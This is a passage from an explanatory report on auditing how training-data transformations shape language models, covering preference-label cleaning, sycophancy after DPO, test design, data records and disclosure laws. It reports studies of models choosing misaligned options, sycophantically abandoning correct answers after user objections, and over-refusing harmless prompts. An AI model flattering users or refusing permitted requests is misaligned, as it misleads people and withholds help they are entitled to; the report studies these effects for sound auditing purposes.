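The largest gain in the last column, 3.5 percentage points, is five more correct pairs out of 142. These results come from a single full run for each version, and one run used an older build of the training software. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the last fifth of training five times for each version, starting from a shared checkpoint. On the flipped pairs, every run with repaired labels beat every run with the original ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, although runs that share most of their training probably vary less than independent ones.

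The cleaning was itself a transformation that relied on Gemini's judgment of which answer was better. Gemini's instructions gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example guideline, and the repaired version reversed 2,890 human choices based on its judgments. When the researchers also had Llama and Claude models review the test pairs, all three models agreed on only 48 percent of them. Higher accuracy on the flipped pairs therefore shows closer agreement with Gemini. The gain of about half a point on the original human labels is better evidence that cleaning helped, because it doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments of the test data.

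### Which effects survive later training

A change in a pretrained model matters less if later training removes it. Tice and colleagues put all four of their models through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary one, the opposite of what an auditor would have expected after testing only the pretrained models. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make a bad behaviour easier to train away.

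The benefits of the comments that Minder and colleagues added also depended on later training. They shrank when the SFT answers came from ordinary datasets instead of a model writing in the same voice as the comments.

The two pretraining studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of training, whereas in the other study, comments added late did not improve results on the dilemmas. The studies also used different added text and different tests, either of which could explain the difference. Until someone separates these factors, a low-compute trial late in training may miss effects that a transformation has when applied early.

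Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how later training stages interact. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. From these they built 11 training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0 to 100 percent of the set in steps of 10. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order.

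When the models answered directly, they favoured the majority group more strongly than the data did. This pattern remained when the researchers compared full probabilities, so it was not just a result of counting only each model's most probable answer. That method counts an option with a 60 percent chance as the model's answer every time. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. On questions the training had not covered, the shift was smaller and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers.

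Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the preferences in 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democratic answers ranged from 0 to 99 percent. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, as the ideal case predicts for balanced pairs. The most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance with DPO. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance for certain starting versions.

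Models that give the same answers can differ in how easily those answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues tried five methods of changing the models' answers, some applied while the model was in use and others to its weights. Among versions that ended up favouring Republican answers, those that had favoured them since the first stage changed fewer answers under all five methods than those that had started out neutral.

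### Two answers about sycophancy in the same data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* found that DPO on Olmo 3's preference data changed general sycophancy only slightly, while Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled.

The two studies trained different models, but this probably explains little. The inspection study used Llama 3.1 8B, and Blank and colleagues mainly used Olmo 3 7B. They also trained Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, on the full Olmo preference data, and its rate more than doubled as well. Its SFT data differed from the inspection study's, so the match isn't exact.

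A difference between the tests is a more likely explanation. The inspection study took its benchmarks from three earlier papers, two of which Blank and colleagues describe as work on single-turn conversations. In a typical single-turn test, the user gives an opinion along with the question. Blank and colleagues instead had the user object in a second turn.

The model in the inspection study also scored high on sycophancy before DPO, which left little room for an increase. Olmo 3's score was also already high in the two-turn test when the user named a wrong answer. With the same model and data, whether the effect was visible depended on whether the user named a wrong answer.

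A third measure moved in the opposite direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) pushed Olmo 3's activations in a direction associated with sycophancy and scored how much more sycophantic its answers became. The push had less effect after DPO than before. Their score subtracts the model's sycophancy without the push, so it would also fall if that starting level had risen.

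All three results can be true of one model. It could flatter users no more than before, resist a push towards flattery, and still abandon correct answers more readily. An auditor who ran only one test might report that preference training had left sycophancy unchanged, reduced it or increased it, depending on the test.

Inspection may also have missed the increase because the method's last step compares each cluster with the rest of the dataset, which subtracts anything that all the pairs share. Apart from the physics cluster, the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in the data. If the cause is instead a faint difference between two writers that appears in every pair, the subtraction will remove much of it. The two-turn test used multiple-choice questions, which could not have revealed invented links or compliance with unsafe requests.

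Several researchers from the inspection study later used the two-turn test in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which also found very few sycophantic answers in the pairs. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything, roughly as a lower learning rate would have done.

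Fel and colleagues succeeded with a different correction. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and penalised the model when its preference between two answers depended on that direction. In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, this kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the benchmark gains. Reward shaping had worked for unsafe compliance, which was visible in the preference pairs, but failed for sycophancy, which was not. The penalty did not need visible examples, but the researchers had to know which behaviour to penalise, and they had learned this from the two-turn test.

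### Designing a test

An auditor can use inspection to decide which behaviours to test and ablation to measure them. The baseline is a model trained exactly as the developer trains it, but without the step being tested. If the step removes text, the auditor also needs a run that removes the same amount at random, because losing any text has effects. For a correction, the matching control is a run with a lower learning rate. Without that control, Fel and colleagues could have mistaken the effect of weaker training for a successful correction.

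Everything except the one thing being tested should stay the same between runs, including the training software. If two steps may interact, the auditor can train four models: one with neither step, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. This would be a good way to test the added comments and the SFT answers written in the same voice.

Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix such things as the order of the examples. Suppose every run with the step scores higher than every run without it. An exact permutation test asks how often this would happen, in either direction, if the step made no difference. With n runs of each version, the answer is

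2 / (number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n)

This gives 2/20, or 10 percent, for three runs of each version, 2.9 percent for four and 0.8 percent for five. With three runs, this test can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold however large the effect is. Adding test questions doesn't help, because it only makes the measurements of the same few models more precise.

The auditor should choose the behaviour tests before training and write down what size of change would matter. Behaviours to test can come from inspection and from the known habits of the models that wrote the data. Each behaviour needs more than one test. For sycophancy, the auditor could use questions that state an opinion as well as the two kinds of objection. Tests on which the baseline scores close to 0 or 100 percent are of little use. Some questions should cover topics that the transformation did not touch.

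Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. If a step does nothing and the auditor tests 20 behaviours at the 5 percent level, on average one will seem to change. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this, but reaching the new threshold of 0.25 percent takes at least six runs of each version. It is usually better to name two or three main behaviours in advance and retest any others that seem to change.

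The computing time needed depends mostly on the stage of training. Song and colleagues estimated that 100 DPO runs on HH-RLHF would take 2,600 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, or 26 hours per run. Five runs of each of two versions would therefore take 260 hours. They inspected the same data in under 10 hours, plus 8,500 calls to Gemini. In pretraining, each model trained by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on the faster H100, so ten runs would take about 200,000 hours.

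The ten runs would take less compute if they all branched from one model trained up to midtraining. Midtraining was about a tenth of total training for Tice and colleagues, so ten branches would take about as much compute as one more full run. This design suits steps that the developer applies late in training, but it can't measure the effect of a filter that acts from the beginning.

Training smaller models also saves computation, but it carries a similar risk. Judging by parameter and token counts, the smaller models that Minder and colleagues trained took about a ninth of the computation of the larger ones. They showed an advantage of 4 points, compared with 19 for the larger models. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a step is harmless at full scale. A developer who can do only one full-scale run of each version can still use small runs to estimate how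 much scores vary between seeds, and report the full-scale difference next to that estimate.

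## Writing a record that others can check

Test results are much less useful if nobody can later tell which version of a step produced them or what the step was for. A written record keeps this information in one place, where someone outside the project can check it or disagree with it.

### What the record contains

Each transformation needs its own record, with eight entries:

- The rule, in enough detail to run it again. For a filter, this means the version of the code, the classifier and the threshold. For rewriting, it means the prompt and the exact version of the rewriting model, since a newer version would write different text.
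- The purpose, meaning the problem the developer wanted to solve.
- The judgment behind the rule, in a plain sentence that people can dispute. A developer might remove pages with many repeated lines in order to get rid of spam. The judgment is "text that repeats itself is not worth learning from", which also covers song lyrics.
- Examples of text that the step kept, dropped and changed, drawn at random.
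- Measured effects by group and topic, with sample sizes. Tests that found no effect belong here too.
- The alternatives that the developer rejected, and why.
- The person responsible, who can explain the step and has the authority to change it.
- The date of each change and the reason for it.

The record should include examples so that readers can see what the rule does to real text. It also needs measurements of how often the rule goes wrong, because if that happens in 1 percent of cases, 20 random examples will contain no mistakes 82 percent of the time.

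Rejected alternatives are easy to leave out of the record because the finished dataset contains no trace of them. Suppose a developer sets a quality threshold of 0.6 after trying 0.4, which kept twice as many pages in informal English but lowered a benchmark score by half a point. If the record lists only 0.6, the threshold looks like a technical setting, whereas readers who also see the results for 0.4 can recognize the trade-off and argue about it.

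### Datasheets and data cards

Existing documentation mostly describes whole datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. They wrote questions for dataset creators about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

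Apart from a space for comments, the part on processing has only three questions: what processing the creators did, whether they saved the raw data, and whether their software is available. The answers could give an auditor everything needed to measure keep rates, but a developer could answer all three without giving a reason for any step.

Some of the other questions come closer, such as whether the processing could lead to unfair treatment of some groups and what share of the dataset each subpopulation makes up. But the question about shares covers only the finished dataset, so the answer would not show that a filter had halved a group's share. No question covers the judgment behind a processing step, the alternatives to it or who approved it. Some of these gaps are deliberate, because Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking where data came from or how versions differ,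 or for proving what a dataset contains.

"Datasheets for Datasets" opposes automating datasheets because it wants dataset creators to reflect on their choices. For the record of a single step, it makes sense to automate only part of the work. Software can log the code version, the date and the number of documents removed more reliably than a person can, but a person has to write down the step's purpose and the judgment behind it.

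An early draft by Gebru and colleagues put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, and product teams tended to avoid answering them. The researchers therefore moved these questions into the stages they concerned and reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Their experience suggests that the sentence about the judgment should likewise sit next to the code version, not in a separate ethics document.

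*Data Cards* (2022) offers templates that developers can adapt, and emphasises facts that people cannot discover by examining the data. The data does not show which documents were dropped or which thresholds were rejected, so a developer could add all eight entries to a data card. But a card for a whole dataset can hide the effects of single steps. If one filter removes mostly women's writing and the next removes mostly men's, the totals may look balanced even though both filters need attention.

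### Recording the reasons for single labels

A record of a whole step still doesn't explain why a particular answer received the preferred label. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, stored the reasons for every label in a small dataset about refusing unsafe requests. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt: its topic, whether the user presents it as study, history or fiction, and whether it asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions. Four describe the answer: whether it refuses, gives useful information, includes caveats or points to sources of help.
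2. Eight handwritten rules turn the attributes into a verdict. For example, if the topic is sensitive, the user asks for a method and the answer refuses, the verdict is "justified refusal".
3. A fixed ranking compares the verdicts for two answers. From best to worst, it runs: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. A pair gets no label if the verdicts tie or if no rule applies to one of the answers.

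Of 481 pairs, 465 received a label. Because the researchers had stored the attributes, they could recompute every label without rerunning the language model. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules could give the same answer conflicting verdicts. No rule applied to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes.

In one pair, a user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One answer discussed some, and the other declined to analyse advertising for legal services. Llama had classified the topic as harmless, so the verdicts were helpful compliance for the first answer and unjustified refusal for the second. Someone who disagrees with this label can say whether they dispute the topic, the description of the answers, the rules or the ranking. Readers can also find judgments that they would probably miss in the labels, such as the fact that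 no rule uses the attribute for caveats, so adding a warning to an answer doesn't change how it is judged.

An earlier version of the procedure gave 65 of the 465 pairs the opposite label. In that version, Llama read each prompt together with one of the answers, and in 291 of the 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently depending on the answer. Lyu and Rahmani then had Llama read each prompt alone and used that description for both answers. They also changed the instructions slightly, so the shared description may not account for every reversed label.

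The reversed labels affected training. The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B five times on each set of labels. With the new labels, the model refused an average of 40.8 percent of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, compared with 43.8 percent with the original labels. They detected no difference in refusals of toxic prompts.

None of this shows that the new labels are correct. Lyu and Rahmani distinguish between a label that others can reproduce and one based on correct attributes. If Llama misclassifies a question about the history of explosives as a request for instructions, the rules will label a useful answer as harmful compliance, and anyone who recomputes the label will get the same wrong result.

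Such misreadings were common for some attributes. Six people described 200 prompts, and the researchers compared Llama's descriptions with the most common human answer. Among the prompts they could compare, Llama labeled 73 as asking for step-by-step instructions, compared with only 30 in the human answers. Llama also failed to fill in the attributes for eight prompts, all from a group of 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It responded to those eight with refusals and encouragement to seek help. In a larger dataset, failures like these could remove many of the most sensitive prompts, so a record should count such failures by topic.

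The labels also depend on which model reads the prompts. The researchers repeated the calculation with two other models' descriptions of the prompts and left everything else the same:

| Model that described the prompts | Labels kept | Labels reversed | Labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 409 | 46 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 396 | 40 | 29 |

Changing the model therefore reversed or removed 12 to 15 percent of the labels. This doesn't show which model was right. The two replacements also ran at lower numerical precision than Llama, which may explain some of the difference.

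An auditor who can't check every attribute should start with the ones that affect the most labels. Lyu and Rahmani changed one prompt attribute at a time. Changing "asks for step-by-step instructions" from yes to no reversed only 2 of 109 labels, because most of those prompts also asked for a method. Changing the topic from harmless to sensitive reversed 133 of 282 labels and removed another 53. Llama's frequent mistakes on the instructions attribute therefore matter less here than a small number of wrong topics would. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether people find more mistakes with these records than without them.

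### A dated change log

The numbering of the eight rules skips from 3 to 5 because the researchers removed a rule. A change log should keep each removed rule, with the date and reason for its removal, so that nobody reintroduces it by accident.

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) published a log of this kind for an experiment in which a model learned to move a robot arm to a cube. Tu registered the plan before training and recorded later changes as numbered, dated amendments. Most amendments come with a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the files.

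The training data included written reasons for the robot's moves, and Tu built three automatic rules to remove bad ones. The first tested whether the directions were consistent, the second tested the reasons against the true positions of objects, and the third looked for empty statements. The log covers what happened to the filter over three days in July 2026:

- On July 6, Tu added the filter and planned blinded audits of the examples it dropped.
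- On July 7, Tu corrected how the first rule classified sentences, then reduced the second rule to an advisory flag. A further amendment that day did the same for the rest of the coherence filter.
- On July 8, Tu changed the software so that none of the three rules could remove an example.

The audits had found that the first two rules measured coherence instead of correctness, so many of the reasons the rules rejected were not wrong. A reason can easily have one property without the other. For example, "The cube is on the left, so I will move left" is coherent but incorrect if the cube is on the right.

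All 2,791 examples stayed in the training data, so someone writing a datasheet could truthfully say that the filter removed nothing. Another developer might then use the same two rules to look for incorrect reasons. The log prevents this by recording why Tu stopped relying on the rules.

Dates also show what someone knew when they made a choice. Tu fixed the final rules for analysing the experiment after collecting the results but before calculating any p-values, and disclosed that the raw success counts were already visible. A developer who sets a filter's threshold should similarly record whether they had seen the benchmark scores for each option.

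The log has some gaps. The published table has no hash for three of the first four amendments, and some supporting files are not public. But Tu corrected later mistakes openly. The plan labelled some measurements as centimetres when they were in grid units of 0.45 centimetres, and a later amendment corrected the label without changing the analysis.

### Tracing data to a written standard

A developer with a written standard can also record which part of it each example is meant to teach. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* describes a project that came close to doing this, in which experts judged and rewrote answers according to an Islamic framework. The experts labelled three models' answers to each prompt as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept only the prompts with at least one unacceptable answer.

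The project's software logged and linked the prompts, answers and labels, so someone with access to the logs could trace any of the 5,386 preference pairs back to an expert's decision. However, the paper does not describe any tag that shows which principle decided an example. An answer might have been labelled "unacceptable" because it ignored a disagreement among scholars, or because it used the disagreement as an excuse not to answer. The label doesn't distinguish these faults, which need opposite corrections.

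Tags would be especially useful because people who share a standard can still apply it differently. The three senior experts who led the teams later compared answers from the trained models blind. Their agreement was low (κ = 0.14), although all three preferred the model trained on the curated answers to the baseline overall. If the experts had tagged each choice with the principle behind it, the researchers could have checked whether the experts interpreted or weighted a principle differently.

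The team also left out a small number of examples because reviewers could not agree on them. The record should include these examples, since they show where the standard is unclear. After the experts approved the answers, a language model corrected the grammar and style, and the team used a model to translate between Arabic and English. Reviewers checked 50 translations from each of the three teams. Both the editing and the translation could change what an answer claims, so each needs its own record.

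### A record for Olmo 3's rejected answers

The table shows a completed record for the rule that produced the rejected answers for Olmo 3's reasoning models. The facts come from Ettinger and colleagues, but the sentence stating the judgment is an auditor's interpretation of the rule. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model before and after preference training, averaged over three runs.

| Entry | What the developers published | What an auditor should ask for |
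|---|---|---|
| Rule | For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Both reason before answering. | The exact versions of the code and models, and the settings for generating answers |
| Purpose | To improve reasoning after imitating Qwen3 32B had stopped helping | Which behaviours the team wanted to leave unchanged |
| Judgment | "On any prompt, the larger model's answer is better than the smaller model's." | Whether the team accepts this sentence for all prompts, including the 11,881 about safety |
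| Examples kept, dropped and changed | The team filtered the preferred answers by topic and for claims that another developer had made the model. It left the rejected answers unfiltered. | Random pairs from each of the 21 prompt sources, and the preferred answers that the filters removed |
| Measured effects | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025): 57.6 to 62.7. Programming (LiveCodeBench): 67.8 to 75.1. Following instructions (IFEval): 77.9 to 75.9. Safety: 65.8 to 67.7. | Safety results by group and type of request, and tests in which the user objects to a correct answer |
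| Rejected alternatives | Further imitation, which lowered scores. Having a judge rank answers from many models, because few open reasoning models were available. | Other pairs of models that the team tried |
| Person responsible | The description of the rule names nobody. | A name or a role |
| Dates | The report appeared in 2025. | The date of each change, and the scores the team had seen by then |

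The sentence in the third row is stronger than the team's claim. Ettinger and colleagues describe Qwen3 0.6B as weaker overall, but the rule treats it as weaker on every prompt. The difference matters most for safety prompts, where a small model may refuse a dangerous request that a larger one answers well.

For the examples, the developers could follow Geng and colleagues, who manually compared pairs of responses from two smaller Qwen models. They found that only the larger model was right in some pairs on mathematics and programming, and that it gave more detail in some pairs on factual questions. A record should also include how often each difference occurs, because "more detail" could be a merit or a preference for length.

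The record needs to specify which model each measured effect applies to. Preference training hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat model's average safety score, but it lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's from 92.1 to 88.9. The benchmark gains may not carry over to other models. When Curci and colleagues trained four other models on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the average scores changed by between −0.14 and +0.32 percentage points.

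The record should also cover informal checks. The Olmo team used benchmarks to choose among versions of the model, but they also asked each version a set of questions and judged the answers by impression, which they call "vibe-tests". If those impressions influenced which version the team released, they were judgments about how the model should behave, so the record should include the questions and answers.

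Some effects are discovered only after release. Blank and colleagues published their finding about sycophantic agreement in the chat model the year after Olmo 3 appeared, so the first version of a record for that model's pairs could not have included it. The developers could add the finding as a new dated entry and leave the earlier entries unchanged, so that readers can see what the team knew when it chose the rule.

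## What developers disclose and what the law requires

An auditor can fill in much of that record for Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI published so much about how it built the model. With most other models, the auditor depends on what the developer chose or was legally required to disclose. California and the European Union now require public summaries of training data, but the largest developers give little detail in theirs about how they processed the data.

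### Processing in developers' own reports

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford publish, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Three indicators in its December 2025 edition cover whether a developer discloses which data processing methods it used, what each method was for, and how it carried each one out. Processing here means anything that substantively changes the content of the data, so converting files to another format doesn't count.

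In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators, including these three, to 41 releases from 17 model families. They classed 27 as open-weight, meaning the developer published the model's parameters but little of the data or code behind them. For the other 14, the developer also published training code and enough about the data for outsiders to reproduce it.

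All 14 fully open releases met all three processing indicators. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 14 stated the purpose of processing, 10 the methods and 6 the techniques. Purposes are probably the easiest to state. Google's three Gemma releases, for example, got credit for purpose but not for methods or techniques.

A developer gets credit for disclosing its methods only if it discloses all of them. One that described nine steps out of ten would score the same as one that described none, so a developer that scored zero may still have disclosed something useful.

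The table shows how many of the three indicators each open-weight release met, in the order that Islam and Zaman compared them.

| Family | Processing indicators met, from first release to last |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 3, 0, 3 |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3, 0, 3, 3 |
| Gemma (Google) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 0, 1, 3, 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
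| Mistral | 0, 0, 0 |

Between one release and the next, developers lost credit on these indicators 13 times and gained it nine times. Six of the gains only restored disclosures that earlier Llama or Falcon releases had made. The other three were in the Phi family, and the next Phi release lost them all. No family ended with a higher score than it started with, and Qwen and DeepSeek ended lower.

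Islam and Zaman counted an earlier description only if the later release explicitly said that it still applied, so a release could lose credit even if the developer hadn't deleted anything. If Alibaba processed the data for Qwen 2 exactly as it had for Qwen 1 but didn't say so, Qwen 2 would lose the credit. This rule is reasonable for an auditor, because nobody outside the company can tell an unchanged step from an abandoned one. Islam and Zaman recommend that every release state which earlier descriptions still apply, and doing so would take a few lines.

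ChatGPT produced the first version of the scores, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources. The second researcher saw the first one's decisions, so the study doesn't show how often two people working independently would agree.

Details about processing are more useful when the developer also names the sources. Meta's report on Llama 1 lists seven sources with their shares, including 15 percent from C4, so a reader can look up what Dodge and colleagues found about C4's blocklist and know roughly how much of the data it affects. The report on Llama 3.1 meets all three processing indicators but gives only broad categories, such as 50 percent general knowledge and 17 percent code. An auditor can learn more about Meta's own filters from it than from the Llama 1 report, but less about any filtering done before Meta got the data.

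Even among the fully open releases, only three of the 14 met the indicator on how much of the data comes from each domain, such as news or social media, and none met the indicator on languages. An auditor who wants to know how the filters changed the mix has to work it out from the published data.

The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out pair-building rules, filters on SFT data and augmentations used for reward models. The Olmo team could not have gained credit for explaining delta learning, or lost credit for leaving "Chinese political values" undefined. A developer can also get credit for stating the purpose of a step without explaining the judgment behind it. "To improve quality" is a purpose, but it doesn't specify whose writing the developer considers good.

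### What California requires

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect in January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before they make a generative AI system available to people in the state. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that fine-tuning another company's model can make a company subject to the law.

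The summary has to cover 12 topics. On processing, the developer must state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and what those efforts were for.

Earlier drafts of the law, reproduced in California Assembly and Senate committee documents, required "a description of" any cleaning or processing. The final text replaced those words with "whether". The drafts would have required a developer who used C4's blocklist to describe it, and a reader might then have asked what other text contains the listed words. Under the law as passed, the developer could arguably comply by answering "yes, to remove offensive material".

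Two other topics, synthetic data and labels, are relevant to data transformations. A developer must say whether it used synthetic data, but explaining why is optional. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that rewrites web pages has to give its purpose. It does if rewriting counts as modifying a dataset, but not if it counts only as generating synthetic data. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels. A developer with preference pairs could presumably answer "preferred and rejected" without saying who or what chose between them.

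AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Sharron and colleagues discuss enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which would leave the state and the courts to decide how much detail developers must disclose.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content, using an official template. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request.

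The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what the public summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference data is within its scope. In this respect it is broader than the study by Islam and Zaman. But it mostly requires details about where data came from. In the section on processing, providers must disclose matters that affect people's legal rights, chiefly how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. Anything else about processing is optional.

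The Commission left out the rest on purpose, to balance transparency against trade secrets. In its notice, it treats "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential, and it doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of their sources.

This makes one of the notice's aims harder to achieve. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, and so guard against discrimination. The audits of filters found that quality classifiers and blocklists have some of the largest effects on whose writing remains. A company that knows a model was trained on Common Crawl, but not how the provider filtered it, has little basis for judging the data's diversity.

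Annex XI of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to go further than the summary and cover data curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering, as well as the key design choices in training and the reasons for them. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to explain why they chose a transformation, but the public has no right to see the documentation. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare it unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, though they still have to publish the summary.

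The EU began enforcing these duties in August 2026. A provider that fails to publish an adequate summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI has published summaries under both laws, so they show how one company answered two different sets of questions.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It says that OpenAI processes data using "a variety of techniques" to make its models perform better and more accurately. The only more specific step it mentions is reducing the amount of personal information in the data. The summary therefore states whether OpenAI processed the data and why, which is all that the wording of section 3111 requires about processing.

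OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU template, covers one model in seven pages. It mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. The passage on illegal content says the company's measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so a reader can't tell which of these OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional box for other information about processing.

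The table compares the two summaries with the Olmo 3 report on the points that an auditor of data transformations would look up first.

| Question | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, EU | Olmo 3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which filters did the developer use? | Names only steps to reduce personal information | Names quality, safety and personal-information filters, deduplication and measures against illegal content | Describes the filters and publishes the code |
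| What did the filters count as good text? | Not stated | Not stated | Names the examples that trained the quality classifier |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | Not stated | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models | Names the models |
| How did the developer build preference pairs? | Not stated | Not stated | Describes the pair-building rules |

The third row shows that the wording of a legal question affects what developers disclose. The EU template includes a question about which models generated the synthetic data, and OpenAI named three. An auditor could test those three for habits that might carry over to GPT-6 Astra, as Blank and colleagues did with the models behind Olmo 3's preference data. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it didn't name, and the summary doesn't include the instructions given to any of the models.

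Other companies' summaries have similar problems. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assesses the summaries that providers publish under the EU law. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that Microsoft also writes that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content. AIAL found no relevant measures in the corresponding section of xAI's summary for Grok.

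The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and 46 models for which AIAL could not find a summary it believes is required. AIAL gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades go mostly to smaller and more open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. The grades cover the whole template, much of which concerns copyright, so a summary can get a good grade without describing filtering well.

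OpenAI's brief disclosure could influence other developers. In January, the law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many companies seemed to have been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish under the California law, and would probably model their own disclosures on these. Anthropic's disclosure is more structured than OpenAI's, but PYMNTS (2026) reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* that both companies gave only broad descriptions and left out details that developers regard as competitively sensitive.

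### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, three days before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*). In its complaint, the company argued that its training datasets and how it uses them are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public".

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the company's three constitutional arguments. First, the company says the law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok, and that this violates the First Amendment unless the state shows that the rule closely fits a compelling interest. Second, it says the law is too vague. Third, it says that making a company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. The company adds that even a partial account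 of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily than other kinds of speech. Its lawyers also point out that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions would remain open whichever side wins.

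The outcome could matter beyond California. Legal experts told Transformer, for its article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad ruling might endanger other disclosure rules, including future ones. A law requiring developers to explain their filters or pair-building rules would have to stay within any limits the court sets.

California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from. Information about processing would be among the most useful for that purpose, but section 3111 requires very little of it. A law that required companies to disclose what share of the text in each dialect they keep would serve the state's stated interest better, though it would also give them more to object to.

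### Thresholds set by the state in China

The Chinese government asks developers to describe their filters and also sets some of the rules the filters must follow. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document with requirements for the training data of public generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

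The developer must assess a source before collecting data from it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful information. After collection, the developer must check the data against the same limit. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and failures of accuracy or reliability in services that especially need to be accurate and reliable. Reviewers must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the finished data, and at least 96 percent of the sample must contain none of these risks.

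The 5 percent rule applies to whole sources, so it is much less precise than a filter on single documents. Suppose two websites each have a million pages, and 4 percent of the pages on the first and 6 percent on the second break the rules. The developer can collect the first site and filter out its 40,000 offending pages, but must exclude the entire second site, including its 940,000 acceptable pages. If the second site is a political forum, the rule removes many ordinary opinions along with the prohibited ones.

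Unlike most company filters, this one has a published threshold and a published list of what the state wants removed, so a critic can see that political conformity is part of the specification without inferring it from keep rates. But the categories are broad, so much still depends on the keywords, classifiers and reviewers that each developer uses to apply them. An auditor would need to examine those, as with any other filter.

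### Contents, reasons and trade secrets

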